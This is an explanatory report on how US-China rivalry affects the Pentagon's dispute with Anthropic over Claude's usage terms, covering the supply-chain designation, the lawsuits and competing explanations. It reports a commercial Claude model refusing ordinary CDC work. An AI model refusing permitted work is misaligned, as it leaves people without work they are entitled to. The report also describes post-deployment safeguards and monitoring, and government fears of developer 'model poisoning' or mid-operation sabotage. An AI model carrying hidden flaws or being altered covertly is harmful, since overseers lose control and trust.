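# How great-power competition affects government relations with private AI developers

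## What are developers' safety terms, and why do they matter to rival states?

Private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and set conditions on their use. A developer's safety terms are the conditions it sets for reasons of safety or ethics. Most customers never run into them, but armed forces and intelligence agencies do, because the terms forbid some of the work they might give a model. Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models, barred its military users from using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means killing without a person deciding on each attack. In early 2026 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War) demanded that Anthropic drop both limits, and the dispute went to federal court.

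Such a quarrel matters more because states have rivals. Great-power competition is the long-running rivalry, short of war, between the most powerful states. In AI, those are mainly the United States and China. The Washington think tank CNAS writes in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as central to its strategic competition with the United States. That is an American reading of Beijing, though Brookings, in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, likewise notes that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defense and attack. American officials have talked this way for a decade. In 2016, Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, argued that the country needed a tactical advantage that China and Russia could not easily copy. For an official who thinks like that, a supplier's conditions raise the question of whether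 the other side's forces face any.

### How a model reaches a military user

A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time, usually passes through several organizations before an analyst uses it. The developer trains it, and a cloud provider hosts it on servers that the government has approved for sensitive data. A prime contractor, which holds the main contract with an agency and hires subcontractors, then builds the model into a product for the agency's staff. A developer may also supply an agency directly.

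The fullest public account of how this works is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California decided one of the cases between Anthropic and the government. Much of the technical detail comes from evidence that Anthropic submitted and the government did not rebut. US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. While Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Gov were in place, a Pentagon agency vetted the company for 18 months and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets it support classified projects.

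Before the Pentagon uses a new Claude model, the cloud providers and the Pentagon also run security tests and their own evaluations. They give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with earlier baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises this testing. It responds to questions and feedback and hands over the model, and then has no further part in the deployment.

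A developer writes its safety terms into a usage policy, which is a contract document. In the Pentagon's case, the companies that agreed to Anthropic's policy were the platform partners. The terms can therefore reach a military user indirectly, through a contract between two private firms.

### What the developer can still enforce after delivery

Developers limit their models in three quite different ways, and public argument about "guardrails" tends to blur them.

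One way a developer can enforce its safety terms is to train the model to refuse certain requests. The effects of this training are stored in the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), so they remain wherever the weights are copied, including onto a classified network. The refusals don't require anyone from the company to be involved. But a trained model can also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic and its partners had to step in so that the agency could do its normal work. Training is also little use against some kinds of misuse, because a request to summarize ten thousand messages looks much the same whether the senders live in the United States or abroad.

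The second way is monitoring software. On the commercial version of Claude, it can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and it sometimes intervenes. On Claude Gov, the software only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the software cannot block anything or change what the model does. Trained refusals and monitoring are both technical safeguards, meaning that they are built into the model or the software around it.

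By January 2026 the Pentagon's version of Anthropic's usage policy was looser than the commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it. The company cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. It also cannot patch a model as software firms patch their programs, because changing a Claude model means training a new one to replace it.

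Once a model is delivered to a classified network, the only safeguards that still operate are the refusals the developer trained into it beforehand. If the government breaches the usage policy, the developer can, like any supplier, sue, let the contract lapse, or withhold the next model, but only if someone tells it about the breach.

In March 2026, the Pentagon raised the fear that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. A court found nothing in the government's record to explain how the company could do so, and the government has since backed away from the claim. That finding does not resolve a separate objection. A military that honors its contracts has to plan around their restrictions even if nobody could detect a violation. In that sense, Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, could accuse Anthropic of seeking a "veto power" over operations.

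### Customer, regulator, sovereign

A government can "override" a safety term in several ways, depending on the role it is acting in.

The government bargains with AI developers as a customer. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to accept an "any lawful use" clause, which lets the government use a model for anything the law allows. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include one. The clause replaces the developer's own list of forbidden uses with the law, so the contract doesn't restrict uses that the law doesn't cover. Anthropic raised this problem about surveillance, arguing that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. A developer can still refuse the clause and lose the sale, and the government can buy from someone else. Nobody in the Anthropic case disputed that the Pentagon may choose its own vendor.

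As a regulator, a government can bind firms even if it buys nothing from them. It would override a safety term by outlawing it, for instance through a statute that voids such terms in defense contracts. Legislation could also restore a restriction that a developer had lost in negotiation. If Congress banned lethal autonomous weapons, a contract permitting "any lawful use" would no longer permit their use.

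A state does not need a developer's agreement to obtain its model. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private production for national defense, and in February 2026 Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use it to obtain Claude without the restrictions. The government could then compel Anthropic to supply Claude even if the company left its policy unchanged.

Government powers do not always fit into one category. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems as a supply-chain risk, as a careful buyer might. But when Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, he was telling other companies whom they could trade with, which buyers cannot ordinarily do. A court held that the statute did not give him that authority.

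None of these acts alone changes a model's weights. A government that wins its "any lawful use" clause may still receive a model that refuses some lawful requests, and it would need someone to retrain the model to change that.

### Where the US-China contest stands in late 2026

On most measurements the best Chinese models trail the best American ones by something like four to eight months. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, in data that seem to run to the end of 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar gap in April 2026, when it put China's DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind (CAISI, 2026). In July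 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat a recent Anthropic flagship in one popular ranking. Axios, in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), suggested that the American lead may have collapsed, but closer testing did not support this, at least for hacking. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best US models got to 28.5. *On Kimi K3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the model's preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. Kimi K3's successor came out in October, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matches an Anthropic model from June on three simulated networks. Headlines about near parity mostly refer to gaps in scores,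 and a small gap in scores can take months to close. Caixin Global, in *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), cites a gap of 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index, and China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), says around 3%. On Epoch's index, the record in November was 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and Epoch AI finds that the top score rises by 14 points a year, so a 3% gap would be about five points, or four to five months.

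It is harder to say whether the lag will shrink. China is short of computing power. Bogaart and colleagues estimate that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, Ahmed (2026) reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one).

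Chinese labs also release models differently, which directly affects safety terms. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes how most of them publish their weights, and by March other developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately. AISI warns that users can then remove its safeguards and that the developer cannot recall it. Kimi K3 had little to remove, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when UK AISI and CAISI tested it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds that the best open-weight model, also Chinese, scores about as well on hacking tasks as the best closed models did half a year earlier. Any state can therefore have roughly last spring's capability without any developer being able to object. American developers can withhold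 only the most recent half year of progress, which is also most of the American lead.

### Why the dependence is new

Governments have usually bought their most important weapons to order. A defense ministry writes the requirement, pays for the development and decides who else may buy the weapon. The contractor often depends on that one customer, and it does not limit which targets a missile may be used against.

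Private investors fund frontier models, companies design them for the general market, and the terms of use exist before the military becomes a customer. Caixin Global puts US private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than a thousandth of that sum. A firm in this position can afford to lose one defense contract. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move its work off Claude if it preferred another supplier.

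Armed forces have long relied on commercial chips and software. When Congress passed what became Section 3252 in 2010, it worried that this reliance would let an adversary sabotage equipment in a global supply chain. It did not write the statute for a domestic supplier with ethical objections to how its products are used.

How much the Pentagon depends on AI developers is open to argument. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that he had many other vendors, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform does offer models from Google, OpenAI and xAI. Fewer developers make the most capable models. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch's index, with Google close behind. If the Pentagon fell out with all three, a year without new models would leave it further behind the frontier than Chinese labs have been on average. But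 it can manage without one of them as long as the others will sell without the disputed term, so a safety term that only one developer insists on gives that developer rather little leverage over a customer as large as the Pentagon.

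## What happened when the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Claude?

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 and did not object to Anthropic's terms until the fall of 2025. According to the appeals judges who later heard part of the dispute, the early use was "in connection with various military operations". Their order appears in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors. Anthropic and the government disagree about why the relationship broke down, but much less about what happened. In August 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out a long list of facts that neither side contested.

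Anthropic's relationship with the federal government grew through the summer of 2025. In June the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the federal government, joined the Pentagon in approving Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. In July Anthropic and the Pentagon reached their agreement worth up to $200 million, under which the company was to help bring AI into work across the department. In August GSA arranged to offer Claude Gov to civilian agencies, Congress and the courts. Anthropic's bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans were in force the whole time, and the Pentagon recorded no supply-chain concern about the company until March 2, 2026.

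Anthropic told the appeals court in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that Pentagon officials had called Claude "far and away the best" model. In the California case, the government did not dispute that, outside the contract talks, its agencies had given Claude's performance good reviews.

### "All lawful uses"

The dispute began in the fall of 2025 (September, by Anthropic's account), when Anthropic and the Pentagon started discussing a new deployment of Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and to sign a clause letting the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude for "all lawful uses". The wording in Hegseth's January 2026 memorandum is "any lawful use".

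Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Starting on December 4, Amodei negotiated by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and they exchanged drafts of contract language for three months. The emails were respectful throughout, in contrast to what both sides later said in public.

Anthropic had different reasons for the two bans. It opposed using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because, having trained and tested the model, it did not believe Claude could do this work reliably, and an error might kill civilians or American troops. Language models make mistakes, and the risk grows when they act with little human supervision. In a January 15 email, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail, and that the company was not second-guessing how the Pentagon ran its operations.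 If a later model were reliable enough, Anthropic would have to find another reason for this ban or drop it.

Anthropic's case against mass surveillance depended less on reliability, although the company did warn that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. Its main point was that the law had not kept up with AI, so a program could be lawful and still be one the company wanted no part in. Better models make that problem worse. This argument is also harder for a government to accept from a supplier, because it is a claim that the law is too weak, and fixing the law is Congress's job.

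Anthropic also gave a reason unrelated to testing, saying that giving up these limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". So the Pentagon was right to see that the company's position rested on conviction as well as engineering concerns.

The Pentagon's position, which hardly changed, was that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, elected leaders answer for how the forces act, and a supplier should not add limits of its own. Michael asked Amodei to trust the Pentagon and its "principle of all lawful use cases", and briefly mentioned the threat environment. Hegseth said publicly that the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". In April, after the dispute had reached the courts, acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post reported by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that "our military needs full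 access to Anthropic's models".

The two sides agreed on more than their rhetoric suggests. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, rather than private companies, makes military decisions, and Hegseth called Anthropic's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons "understandable". They disagreed over whether a limit written into a contract in advance is itself a military decision. Anthropic's usage policy describes the forbidden uses as ones for which Claude "has not been developed or is not ready", much as a manufacturer might state what a product is fit for. Hegseth thought that a private firm was deciding which lawful orders the military could carry out with its tools. Both descriptions fit the ban on autonomous weapons fairly well, but the ban on surveillance looks more like a policy choice than a statement of what Claude is fit for.

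By January the argument was public. Amodei published an essay that called for "a hard line against AI abuses within democracies" and warned about surveillance and autonomous weapons. He discussed the same subject with the *New York Times* on February 12. News stories cited unnamed sources for both sides' positions. In their emails, Michael and Amodei both complained about the "noise", and Amodei also complained about remarks from senior officials.

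### Four days in February

On February 24 Amodei met Hegseth in Washington. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, attended and has given the fullest account of the meeting, which the government does not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He also said that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or that anyone had compromised it.

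Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, the Pentagon would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, anyone affiliated with the department, or any other agency. Alternatively, he said, the Pentagon might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

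The two threats were consistent as bargaining, since either would have hurt the company, but they contradicted each other as descriptions of Claude. Designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk required the Pentagon to treat its products as a danger to be removed from national security systems, while invoking the Defense Production Act would have required it to treat the same products as essential to national security. The district court later took this contradiction as a sign that officials did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage anything.

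Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, writing that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He wrote that the company had never objected to a particular military operation or tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. But he thought that AI could undermine democratic values in a narrow set of cases, and that it could not safely handle some uses.

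At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that Anthropic was a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" trying to make the military obey its terms of service instead of the Constitution. He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He warned that if Anthropic did not help during those months, he would use the full power of the presidency against it, with civil and criminal consequences.

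A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted his own order on X. He accused Anthropic of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He wrote that the president and the American people, not "unelected tech executives," would decide the future of the armed forces. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Removing software from working systems takes time, but the phase-out meant that the Pentagon planned to keep relying on a supplier it was calling a security risk.

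Agencies began to comply within hours. GSA suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, its AI service for other agencies, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. One State Department instruction was to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The following week, the Treasury removed Claude from its systems, and the agency that looks after the nuclear stockpile sent Anthropic stop-work orders. The dispute also hurt customers who had no part in it. More than a hundred companies wrote to Anthropic to ask what the orders meant for them, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

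OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. Amodei wrote an angry memo to his staff, which the news site The Information published on March 4. He called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and said the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly for not supporting Trump. Government lawyers later cited the memo as a reason to distrust the company, but nothing suggests that officials had seen it when they made their decision.

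### The Michael memorandum

The paperwork came after the announcement. Michael's assessment of Anthropic was dated Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received the letters on March 4. Hegseth used two laws, Section 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which gives agencies broader power to exclude suppliers.

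Michael's four-page memorandum was the only explanation for the designation that the district court found in the government's files. In the part about technology, he wrote that AI models are very easy to manipulate, and that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines. He also wrote that Claude might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

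The rest is about Anthropic's conduct, which Michael described as an escalation. By his account, the company had insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon more than the law does and had asked for a role in approving operations. It had then used the negotiations for its own publicity and become "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, its leaders had questioned the use of Claude in military systems during active operations, although its contract with the prime contractor clearly allowed that use. Michael concluded that over those months a manageable business negotiation had turned into an unacceptable threat to national security.

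In a declaration to the court on March 17, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic cannot reach a model after delivery, so it could do neither. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped the point and wrote only about the risk in new versions. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that the real danger was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might secretly build a flaw into a future model before handing it over.

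This later worry at least concerns something Anthropic could physically do. Anthropic trains the models, and it agrees in its brief that it can influence how they behave until they are deployed. The Pentagon relies on its own testing for protection, and that testing might miss a flaw designed to appear only rarely. But the government offered no evidence that its testing would fail, and it did not claim that its audit of the Claude models already in use had found anything wrong. It also conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other company's opaque model.

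The remaining issue was trust, which matters because a buyer who cannot see inside a product has to rely partly on its maker's character. Anthropic's lawyers argued that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's clause without complaint and done the damage quietly. In the court's view, Anthropic's stubbornness over contract terms gave no reason to expect sabotage.

Michael's behavior also fits badly with his memorandum. On the morning of March 4, two days after he called Anthropic an unacceptable threat, he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". Anthropic received the designation later that day.

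### Two disputed episodes

Michael's claim that Anthropic wanted to approve operations stems from a meeting on December 4, 2025. In his March 24 declaration, he said the company's leaders had told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to a red line. Anthropic denies ever asking for an approval role. The district court found no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy, and it read Michael's account as describing an offer to allow exceptions.

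Both sides may be describing the same conversation. A company that offers to lift a ban on request has loosened its terms. But an officer who needed an exception in an emergency would still have to phone a private firm and wait for an answer, so Michael's dislike of the idea is understandable. However, the arrangement would have covered only the banned uses. In his memorandum, Michael wrote of "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which sounds like a say over operations in general, and nobody has produced evidence of that.

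The other episode is less clear. Michael wrote that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. In his March 17 declaration, he traced this to one remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to a company that supplies the Pentagon with software for supporting operations. The government's files don't explain what worried the executive, which could have been the legality or morality of the operation, or whether Claude was up to the task. Michael cited no action by Anthropic to stop the use. Before the events of February 27, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

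A military customer might reasonably find such a remark alarming, especially during an operation. But a supplier that asks how its product is being used, and then confirms that the use is fine, has not interfered. The episode is weak evidence that Anthropic threatened the Pentagon's operations, though it is good evidence that the Pentagon was sensitive to outside scrutiny of them.

### Mythos, and the removal of Claude

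On April 7, while its lawyers were fighting the designation, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to use its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials at several agencies before letting anyone outside the company use Mythos, and later gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software at no cost to national security customers.

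On April 17 Amodei discussed Mythos with senior White House officials, in talks that Anthropic described as "productive and constructive". According to news reports from around that time, the White House budget office was drawing up rules so that agencies could use the model, and NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy it. In late August the government and Anthropic were still discussing how they might work together on Mythos.

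The district court thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. But using a model to look for flaws in an agency's own software may require less trust than depending on it in combat, because the agency can check what the model finds. Different officials may also have wanted different things. The government gave the court neither explanation and submitted no evidence on the point.

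The Mythos talks did not end the Pentagon's ban on Claude. In early March (on the 5th according to the court, on the 6th according to Anthropic), the Pentagon's chief information officer had given every part of the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from its systems and networks. Contracting officers were to write the ban into current and future contracts. On March 26 the district court suspended the Section 3252 designation and the orders of February 27, but it did not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude. The appeals court in Washington, which had jurisdiction over the FASCSA designation, refused on April 8 to suspend it. As MeriTalk reported, contractors could not use Claude for Pentagon work but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could keep working with Anthropic.

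The fate of the $200 million agreement is less clear. In April Anthropic told the appeals court that Hegseth had canceled it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a project that tracks lawsuits, also reports in its case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that the Pentagon canceled its contracts with the company. In the California case, however, the government's lawyers argued that Anthropic had not yet lost any federal contracts.

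The courts have not settled the dispute. In August the district court ruled for Anthropic on the Section 3252 designation. In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

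The Pentagon did not wait for the outcome. In September it said it had "ceased the use of Anthropic products", and it had removed Claude from the Maven Smart System, a military data platform made by Palantir. Replacing Claude had taken about the six months that Trump and Hegseth allowed in February.

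## Is rivalry with China what makes governments override safety terms?

The Pentagon spent six months removing an Anthropic model that its officials had praised, because of two limits it had accepted for more than a year. The race with China is a popular explanation, but much of what happened to Anthropic is easier to explain in other ways. According to the popular explanation, officials who see a rival close behind start to regard any delay as dangerous, so they treat limits set by outsiders as obstacles and rewrite their contracts to remove them. American officials have put parts of this reasoning in writing, but their documents connect the steps only loosely.

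### From the race to the contract clause

The Trump administration's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, opens with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. China is clearly the main opponent, and one part of the plan is about countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The White House urged the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively and told agencies to clear away regulation that slows developers down. It also said agencies should buy language models only from developers whose systems are free of "top-down ideological bias". It did not tell the Pentagon to remove developers' usage policies from its contracts. That same month, the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic while the company's two bans were in force.

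Six months later, Hegseth issued orders based on the idea of a race. In his memorandum of January 9, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that military AI would be "a race for the foreseeable future". He referred to "adversaries" and "the enemy" but never named China. He thought the United States was ahead of them and had to build on its lead. In his account, the pace of commercial innovation in America's own private sector fuels the race. The memorandum is therefore weak evidence that officials feared a rival close behind.

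Fear of delay is much better documented. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (alignment usually means getting an AI system to behave as people intend). He told officials to get new models into use within 30 days of their public release, and to make this a main criterion in purchasing. He also wanted monthly figures on how quickly his priority projects were deploying AI.

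Hegseth then addressed what he called "blockers", telling the department to approach questions of risk "as if we were at war" and setting up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. The blockers he listed include data sharing, security approvals, testing, contracting and hiring. Nearly all of them are part of the Pentagon's own bureaucracy, and developers' usage policies are not on the list.

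Hegseth dealt with usage policies later, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". He first ruled out diversity programs and models with ideological "tuning", then wrote that the department needs models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

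Ideology and lawful authority are therefore the reasons given closest to the clause. Hegseth presumably saw the clause as part of the race too, since the whole list of instructions, from speed to usage policies, follows an introduction about winning "this race to maintain Military AI Dominance". But he did not claim anywhere in the memorandum that a usage policy had slowed the military down, or that a foreign power had gained from one.

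The order of events is a bigger problem for the race explanation. The administration was already talking about a race in July 2025, when the Pentagon was still content with Anthropic's terms. Pentagon negotiators asked for "all lawful uses" that fall, before Hegseth made the demand a general rule. Something else probably changed between July and the fall, and two developments that had little to do with China may explain it. The first is that the new talks were about GenAI.mil, through which Hegseth wanted to give AI models to three million military and civilian staff. A restriction that hardly matters to a few specialist teams is more of a nuisance across a whole department. The second is a change in who was in charge. Michael told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that reorganizations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessing supply-chain risks from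 AI.

### Four explanations and what each would lead one to expect

At least three things besides rivalry with China could explain the Pentagon's conduct. The United States was fighting, or about to fight, in Venezuela and Iran. Officials said that elected leaders, not companies, command the armed forces. And the administration may have wanted to punish a company it disliked. All four explanations could be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about the demand and what would follow a refusal.

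| Main cause | What one would expect of the demand | What one would expect after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | Officials justify it by what China can do, and press harder as China catches up | The Pentagon holds on to the best model it can get, by compulsion if necessary |
| An active war | It begins with the fighting, or just before, and concerns uses the operation needs | Officials put off any break until the fighting is over |
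| Civilian command of the military | It applies to every developer, in peace as well as war | The Pentagon buys from someone else and leaves the matter there |
| Domestic politics or retaliation | It falls mainly on companies that are out of favor | The penalty follows public criticism and exceeds what security requires |

### Where China is missing from the record

If rivalry with China drove the decision, the government's documents should show it. The district court quoted Michael's four-page memorandum at length, and the quoted passages are about Anthropic and never mention China. Government lawyers cited only one remark from three months of emails, a comment by Michael about "the threat environment" that the court called "elliptical". China comes up in the court's own reasoning only because the judge relied on a recent case about Hesai, which the Pentagon had labeled a "Chinese military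 company".

This silence is not conclusive. Michael was trying to show that Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply-chain risk, and China's progress would not have helped him. Hegseth's January memorandum also has a classified annex, which may be more specific about adversaries. But the administration readily names China when it has a complaint. In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale campaigns to extract American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

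Officials' actions in February are more informative than their omissions. If the government had mainly feared losing ground to China, it should have carried out Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have kept a leading model under American control. Instead, it excluded the company. Legal doubts about the act may have contributed to that choice, but the Pentagon could also have kept using Claude under the old terms while it looked for a replacement.

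Anthropic was an odd target for a government preoccupied with China. In September 2025 the company had cut off Chinese-controlled firms, and it had lobbied in Washington to restrict their access to computing power. The essay *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* describes Chinese social media users as amused that the label might fall on such a company, and says Beijing regards Anthropic as the most hawkish of the AI companies. It is hard to believe that officials thought shutting this company out would weaken China's position, though a government could share a company's view of China and still reject its contract terms.

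Later events fit the rivalry explanation better. Within weeks of the designation, senior White House officials were talking to Amodei about Mythos. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June, covers AI for the military and intelligence agencies. It orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows, but lets them grant exceptions of up to a year for reasons such as "operational imperatives". So when a capability matters enough, the government is willing to deal with a company it has quarreled with. One would expect this of a state in a serious contest, though any state that badly wanted the technology might do the same.

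### War came too late to explain the demand

US forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in early January 2026, months after the Pentagon first asked for "all lawful uses". Hegseth's memorandum followed within days of the raid, but both of its file numbers end in "25", which suggests his staff started it in 2025. The attack on Iran came just after the break with Anthropic, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* points out.

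Planning for Iran may well have made officials less patient. Commanders about to start an operation have good reason to dislike uncertainty about their tools, and Michael did complain that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. Even so, a government thinking mainly about the war would hardly have picked that week to expel a supplier. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving away from the Anthropic products that US forces were using in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

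The war mattered more in court. The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2026) refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation, weighing a financial risk to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". The judges did not mention China. The war they relied on began after Trump and Hegseth publicly announced the break but before Hegseth signed the formal determination. It could justify leaving the designation in place, but it does not explain why Hegseth ordered it before the war began.

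### Who commands, and who gets punished

The principle of civilian command fits the demand itself best. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), the Pentagon was putting the same pressure on four leading developers to allow "all lawful purposes". When Trump and Hegseth announced the break on February 27, both complained that a company was trying to dictate to the military, and neither mentioned China.

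In his June directive, Trump invoked rivalry with other countries but gave a different reason for limiting suppliers' control over military AI. He wrote that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties", and he promised a lasting advantage over all adversaries. For suppliers, the concern was interference. Agencies must make sure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or secretly change it. The directive groups American companies with foreign enemies because either could interrupt a mission. Rivalry makes the mission urgent, but the objection to interference would apply against any enemy, or in peacetime.

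Supporters of the Pentagon make much the same argument. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, criticized the August ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026). He accepted that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he objected to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier the military depends on "reserves control over lawful military uses". When the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation in September, Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job.

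The principle does not easily explain the timing, however. The Pentagon used Claude under Anthropic's bans through the end of the Biden administration and for the first months of Trump's, although civilians commanded the military throughout. The principle also cannot explain why officials did more than change suppliers, since buying from another company would have left Anthropic with no say over any operation.

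Domestic politics is also part of the explanation. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quoted a senior Pentagon official saying of Anthropic on February 16, eight days before Hegseth's ultimatum, that "we are going to make sure they pay a price". The same official admitted that cutting the Pentagon's ties with the company would be enormously painful. Trump then called Anthropic "woke" and extended the ban to agencies that have nothing to do with defense. The district court found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if the company had refused without criticizing it publicly.

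The courts have explained the designation differently. In April the appeals court wrote that the "impetus" for it was Anthropic's refusal to permit two uses, while in August the district court pointed to the company's public statements. These findings are easier to reconcile if the demand and the punishment had separate causes. The Pentagon made the demand of four companies, so retaliation cannot explain it. A belief in civilian command could explain the demand, but not why the Treasury had to stop using a chatbot. The district court also saw two tracks inside the government, with Michael negotiating by email while Hegseth prepared a public penalty. Rivalry with China is not needed to explain either the demand or the punishment.

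### The 2024 memorandum: the same rival, different limits

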